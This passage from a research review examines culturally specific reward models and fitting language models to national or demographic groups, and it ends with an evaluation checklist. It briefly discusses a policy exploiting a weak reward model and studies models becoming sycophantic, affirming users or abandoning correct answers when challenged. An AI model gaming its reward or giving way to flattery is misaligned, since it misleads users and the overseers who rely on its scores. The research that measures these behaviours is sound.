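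The results for generative reward models are also indirect, because the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the altered answer rather than the verdict it wrote. On CARB, the rank correlation between the two measures was between 0.53 and 0.69, and it was lowest for values.

The effect of an answer's language on its score varied between reward models. When the researchers scored translations of the same answer, a reward model built on Qwen was most consistent for Chinese prompts, while models built on Llama and Gemma leaned towards English. They suspect the mix of languages in pretraining is responsible, which would make this another bias that reward models inherit from pretraining.

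Zhang and colleagues also present a training run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, as an example of a policy exploiting a weak reward model. The policy's reward peaked at about step 100 and then fell, as did its score on a separate cultural test, while its answers became more random. This looks more like unstable training than exploitation, because the reward would have stayed high if the policy had been exploiting the judge.

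### Stating the criteria first

Zhang and colleagues' proposed remedy, Think-as-Locals, trains a generative reward model to write down how it will judge before it judges. For a conversational prompt, the model lists weighted criteria, explains them, compares the two answers on each criterion and gives a verdict. It is instructed to consider cultural awareness where relevant.

The model learns through GRPO, with a reward that has two parts. It receives +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The second part measures whether the written reasoning made the correct verdict more likely:

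$$\log p(j \mid x, y_1, y_2, z) - \log p(j \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

Here $j$ is the correct verdict, $z$ is the reasoning, and the value is averaged over the verdict's tokens. If the model gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.5 without the reasoning and 0.8 with it, this part equals $\ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$.

The table shows accuracy on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, on which Qwen3-235B scored 76.0%.

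| Base model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 62.6 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 63.6 | 82.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 71.4 | 84.3 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 58.0 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 42.7 | 49.9 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 40.1 | 46.6 |

Most of the gain for the smallest Qwen model probably comes from the training data. RM-R1, an earlier method that also reasons before judging, improved from 54.6% to 75.5% when the researchers retrained it on comparable data, which leaves about 3 points for the new method. About 45% of the training examples were samples set aside while building CARB, so the models were trained on the same kind of question that the benchmark uses. On M-RewardBench, the same Qwen model gained only 3.3 points.

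Training made surface cues matter less, especially when the model wrote out its criteria. But the criteria can be generic. One example asks whether Chinese guests usually arrive on time or slightly late. The untrained model chose slightly late. The trained model weighted accuracy at 60%, relevance at 30% and completeness at 10%, and correctly chose on time. None of these criteria is specific to China, so the model still had to know the custom.

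### Side effects of training on one group's feedback

Even if a policy fits its group better after training, the developer still has to find out what else changed. Two studies have looked at this, using groups defined by demographics instead of nationality.

#### Toxicity and emotional awareness

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Participants rated answers on gender-related topics, all from the same pool, for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Men found the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants, and conservatives 27% higher than liberals.

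The researchers then used DPO to fine-tune seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group's ratings at a time, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Averaged over the seven, training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 3.5 percentage points lower than training on men's. Training on liberals' ratings gave emotional awareness scores 4.9 points higher than training on conservatives', and training on White participants' ratings gave scores 4.6 points higher than training on Black participants'.

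The scores here reflect GPT-4o-mini's standard of emotional awareness, which was the same for every model, so a higher score doesn't mean that a model suits its group better. Black participants already rated the original answers highly, so their ratings provided less signal for changing the models. Only new ratings from Black participants could show whether the model trained on their feedback serves them worse.

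Ali and colleagues found no significant spillover between emotional awareness and toxicity. For example, the models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness did not differ significantly in toxicity. The researchers conclude that training encodes a group's preferences without unintended shifts elsewhere, but another of their experiments showed side effects. Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness lowered toxicity by about 15 points compared with the untrained model, and training on toxicity raised emotional awareness by about 7. Comparing two groups' models only with each other misses any side effect they share, so a developer should also compare each model with the untrained one.

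Taking a majority vote of the same ratings also made training less effective at reducing toxicity. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points and averaging the ratings reduced it by 23, but using the majority's rating reduced it by only 16. Training only on answers that all raters agreed about reduced it by 4.

#### Flattery and giving way under pressure

In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied whether fitting a model to a group changes how readily it flatters users or gives in to them. They fitted four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to 13 groups of Americans, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. Each training pair contrasted a group's most common answer to a survey question with a different answer. They compared naming the group in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

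They first checked whether training moved the models toward the target group in particular, a control that most of the work on countries lacks. On questions where the groups' most common answers differ, the original models picked the target group's answer 29.1% of the time, and another group's answer equally often. After DPO, they picked the target group's answer 40.6% of the time and another group's 28.0%. Naming the group in the prompt gave only 30.2% and 28.2%.

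The side-effect tests gave the models no information about the user's group. To measure flattery, the tests had the models reply to 200 forum posts whose writers forum users had judged to have behaved badly. DeepSeek-V3.2 rated how warmly each reply affirmed the writer, how far it accepted the writer's account and how much it hedged. Two other tests measured whether the models gave way to the user. In one, the models answered about 1,000 factual questions with and without an answer suggested by the user. In the other, they answered 1,000 questions, and after each answer the user objected and asked whether they were sure.

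Three of the seven measures varied with the target group more than chance would explain: how much the model affirmed the writer, how much accuracy it lost when challenged, and how often it abandoned a correct answer. Models fitted to Republicans affirmed the writer less than the originals in all four cases, and models fitted to Democrats affirmed the writer more in three. Models fitted to Democrats also abandoned fewer correct answers under pressure.

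Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If affirmation rises by one standard deviation and hedging falls by one, the average change is zero. Zhao and colleagues found that averaging hides 50% to 70% of the movement. Of the 52 models trained with DPO, nine would appear unchanged on average even though at least one measure had moved by more than a standard deviation.

With the same training pairs, DPO improved cultural fit more than supervised fine-tuning in 83% of cases and changed the style of replies less. Supervised fine-tuning made every model blunter, reducing hedging by more than a point on a five-point scale.

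It is debatable whether a change in affirmation is a side effect. Many of the forum's quarrels concern family duties, and a model fitted to a group that takes those duties seriously should judge them differently. A developer fitting a model to Iraq or Sweden would want some of this change. Abandoning a correct fact under pressure is more clearly a side effect, since no culture's values require it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity about affirmation. They also acknowledge that they trained each model only once, so some differences between groups could come from chance in training.

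### How far to trust the measurements

#### Wording and the order of options

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) varied the format of international survey questions in two ways. The options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or in reverse, and the model answered with either a number or the text of an option. These changes often shifted the answers more than real cultural differences would.

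Surveys still have the advantage of large, carefully drawn samples. Broad findings, such as the models' tendency to favour self-expression, also hold despite the noise. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend counting refusals and checking that answers stay consistent under repeated sampling and changed prompts before treating a score as a cultural trait.

If a model's survey fit is 78, 83, 75 and 84 in four formats, the average is 80 and the standard deviation is about 4, so a gain of 3 points in one format could easily be noise. Comparing the old and new models format by format is more sensitive, because some formats probably raise or lower both models' scores.

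The method of measuring the model's answers also has to stay fixed. Wu and Bodhwani point out that the probability of the first word, the share of sampled answers and the percentages a model outputs when prompted for them are three different quantities. The human figures are uncertain too. If 60% of 50 respondents agree with a statement, the standard error is 7 points, so a model that differs from the survey result by 5 points may match the population exactly.

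#### Country as a stand-in for culture

National borders and languages both fit cultures poorly. CARB groups Spain and Mexico under Spanish, and Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan under Arabic. Many religious and linguistic communities also live in several countries. If most disagreement is within countries, as the survey behind Community Alignment suggests, knowing a user's country also does little to predict what that user wants.

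Zhang and colleagues defend their labels by arguing that these languages correspond to major groupings in large cross-national studies. The practical case for using countries is stronger, because countries have representative surveys and shared laws and customs, and a developer often knows which country a user is in. Wu and Bodhwani consider such labels most defensible for defining and auditing a population, and least defensible as a guide to what its members think.

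Tests by country should also measure the differences between countries, because the usual error score doesn't show whether a model shrinks or exaggerates them. Suppose 60% of people agree with a statement in one country and 40% in another. A model that gives 51% and 49% has almost erased the difference, and one that gives 69% and 31% has nearly doubled it, but both are 9 points off in each country. Questions on which countries agree are also useful, because a model that gives different answers for each country is relying on stereotypes.

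#### Minorities within a country

A model can score well overall and still lose a minority's view. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people choose three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and a model gives them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. Only 10% of the probability is misplaced, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chooses. The test should therefore report rare answers separately.

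National averages still have the advantage of larger samples. Splitting 1,500 respondents by religion, age and region can easily leave only 20 people in a group, and differences between groups that small would mostly be due to chance. Wu and Bodhwani suggest using finer groups only where the data support them, or estimating results for small groups partly from larger ones and stating that assumption. A developer who cares about a particular minority should recruit more of its members.

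#### Models as judges

Nearly every result in this section relies on a language model's judgement. The argument for this is that models cost less and are more consistent than human raters. Their judgements also often agree well with people's, though human raters are an imperfect standard too. In Zhang and colleagues' work, GPT-4o's grades had a correlation of 0.93 with native annotators' grades, and in Ali and colleagues' work, GPT-4o-mini agreed with experts 85% of the time.

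A high correlation can still hide a bias between cultures. If a judge gives every Iraqi answer two points too many, its ranking of Iraqi answers and the correlation within Iraq stay the same. But the comparison between Iraq and Germany is wrong by two points, and a developer might conclude that the model needs no more work on Iraq. The check has to compare the average scores in each culture as well as the ranking of answers. The judge's criteria should also come from a different source than the reward, which was not the case in CultureRL.

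### A checklist

The first test is the reward model's accuracy for each group. The rest of the checklist covers problems that accuracy doesn't measure. For each result, the developer should record who the people were, how many were in each group and how the model's answers were obtained.

| What to measure | On whom | Against which baseline | Result that would show failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy and loss | People from each group who took no part in training | The shared reward model, and one trained on as many comparisons from other groups | No improvement for the group |
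| Reaction to surface cues | Answers that locals have checked | The same answers rephrased | Removing the country's name matters more than reversing the custom |
| Preference for the policy's answers | Several new local raters per prompt | The starting model, and a policy trained for another culture | Locals like the other culture's policy just as much |
| Survey fit, including rare answers | Survey respondents, divided as finely as sample sizes allow | The starting model, across several wordings and option orders | The gain is within the noise, or a minority's answer disappears |
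| Factual accuracy, giving way under pressure, flattery and toxicity | Prompts that don't reveal the user's group | The starting model, and policies trained for other groups, with several training runs each | Any one measure worsens by more than runs normally differ |
| The AI judge's errors | A sample of answers rated by locals in every culture | Agreement among the locals themselves | The judge is harsher or kinder to one culture |
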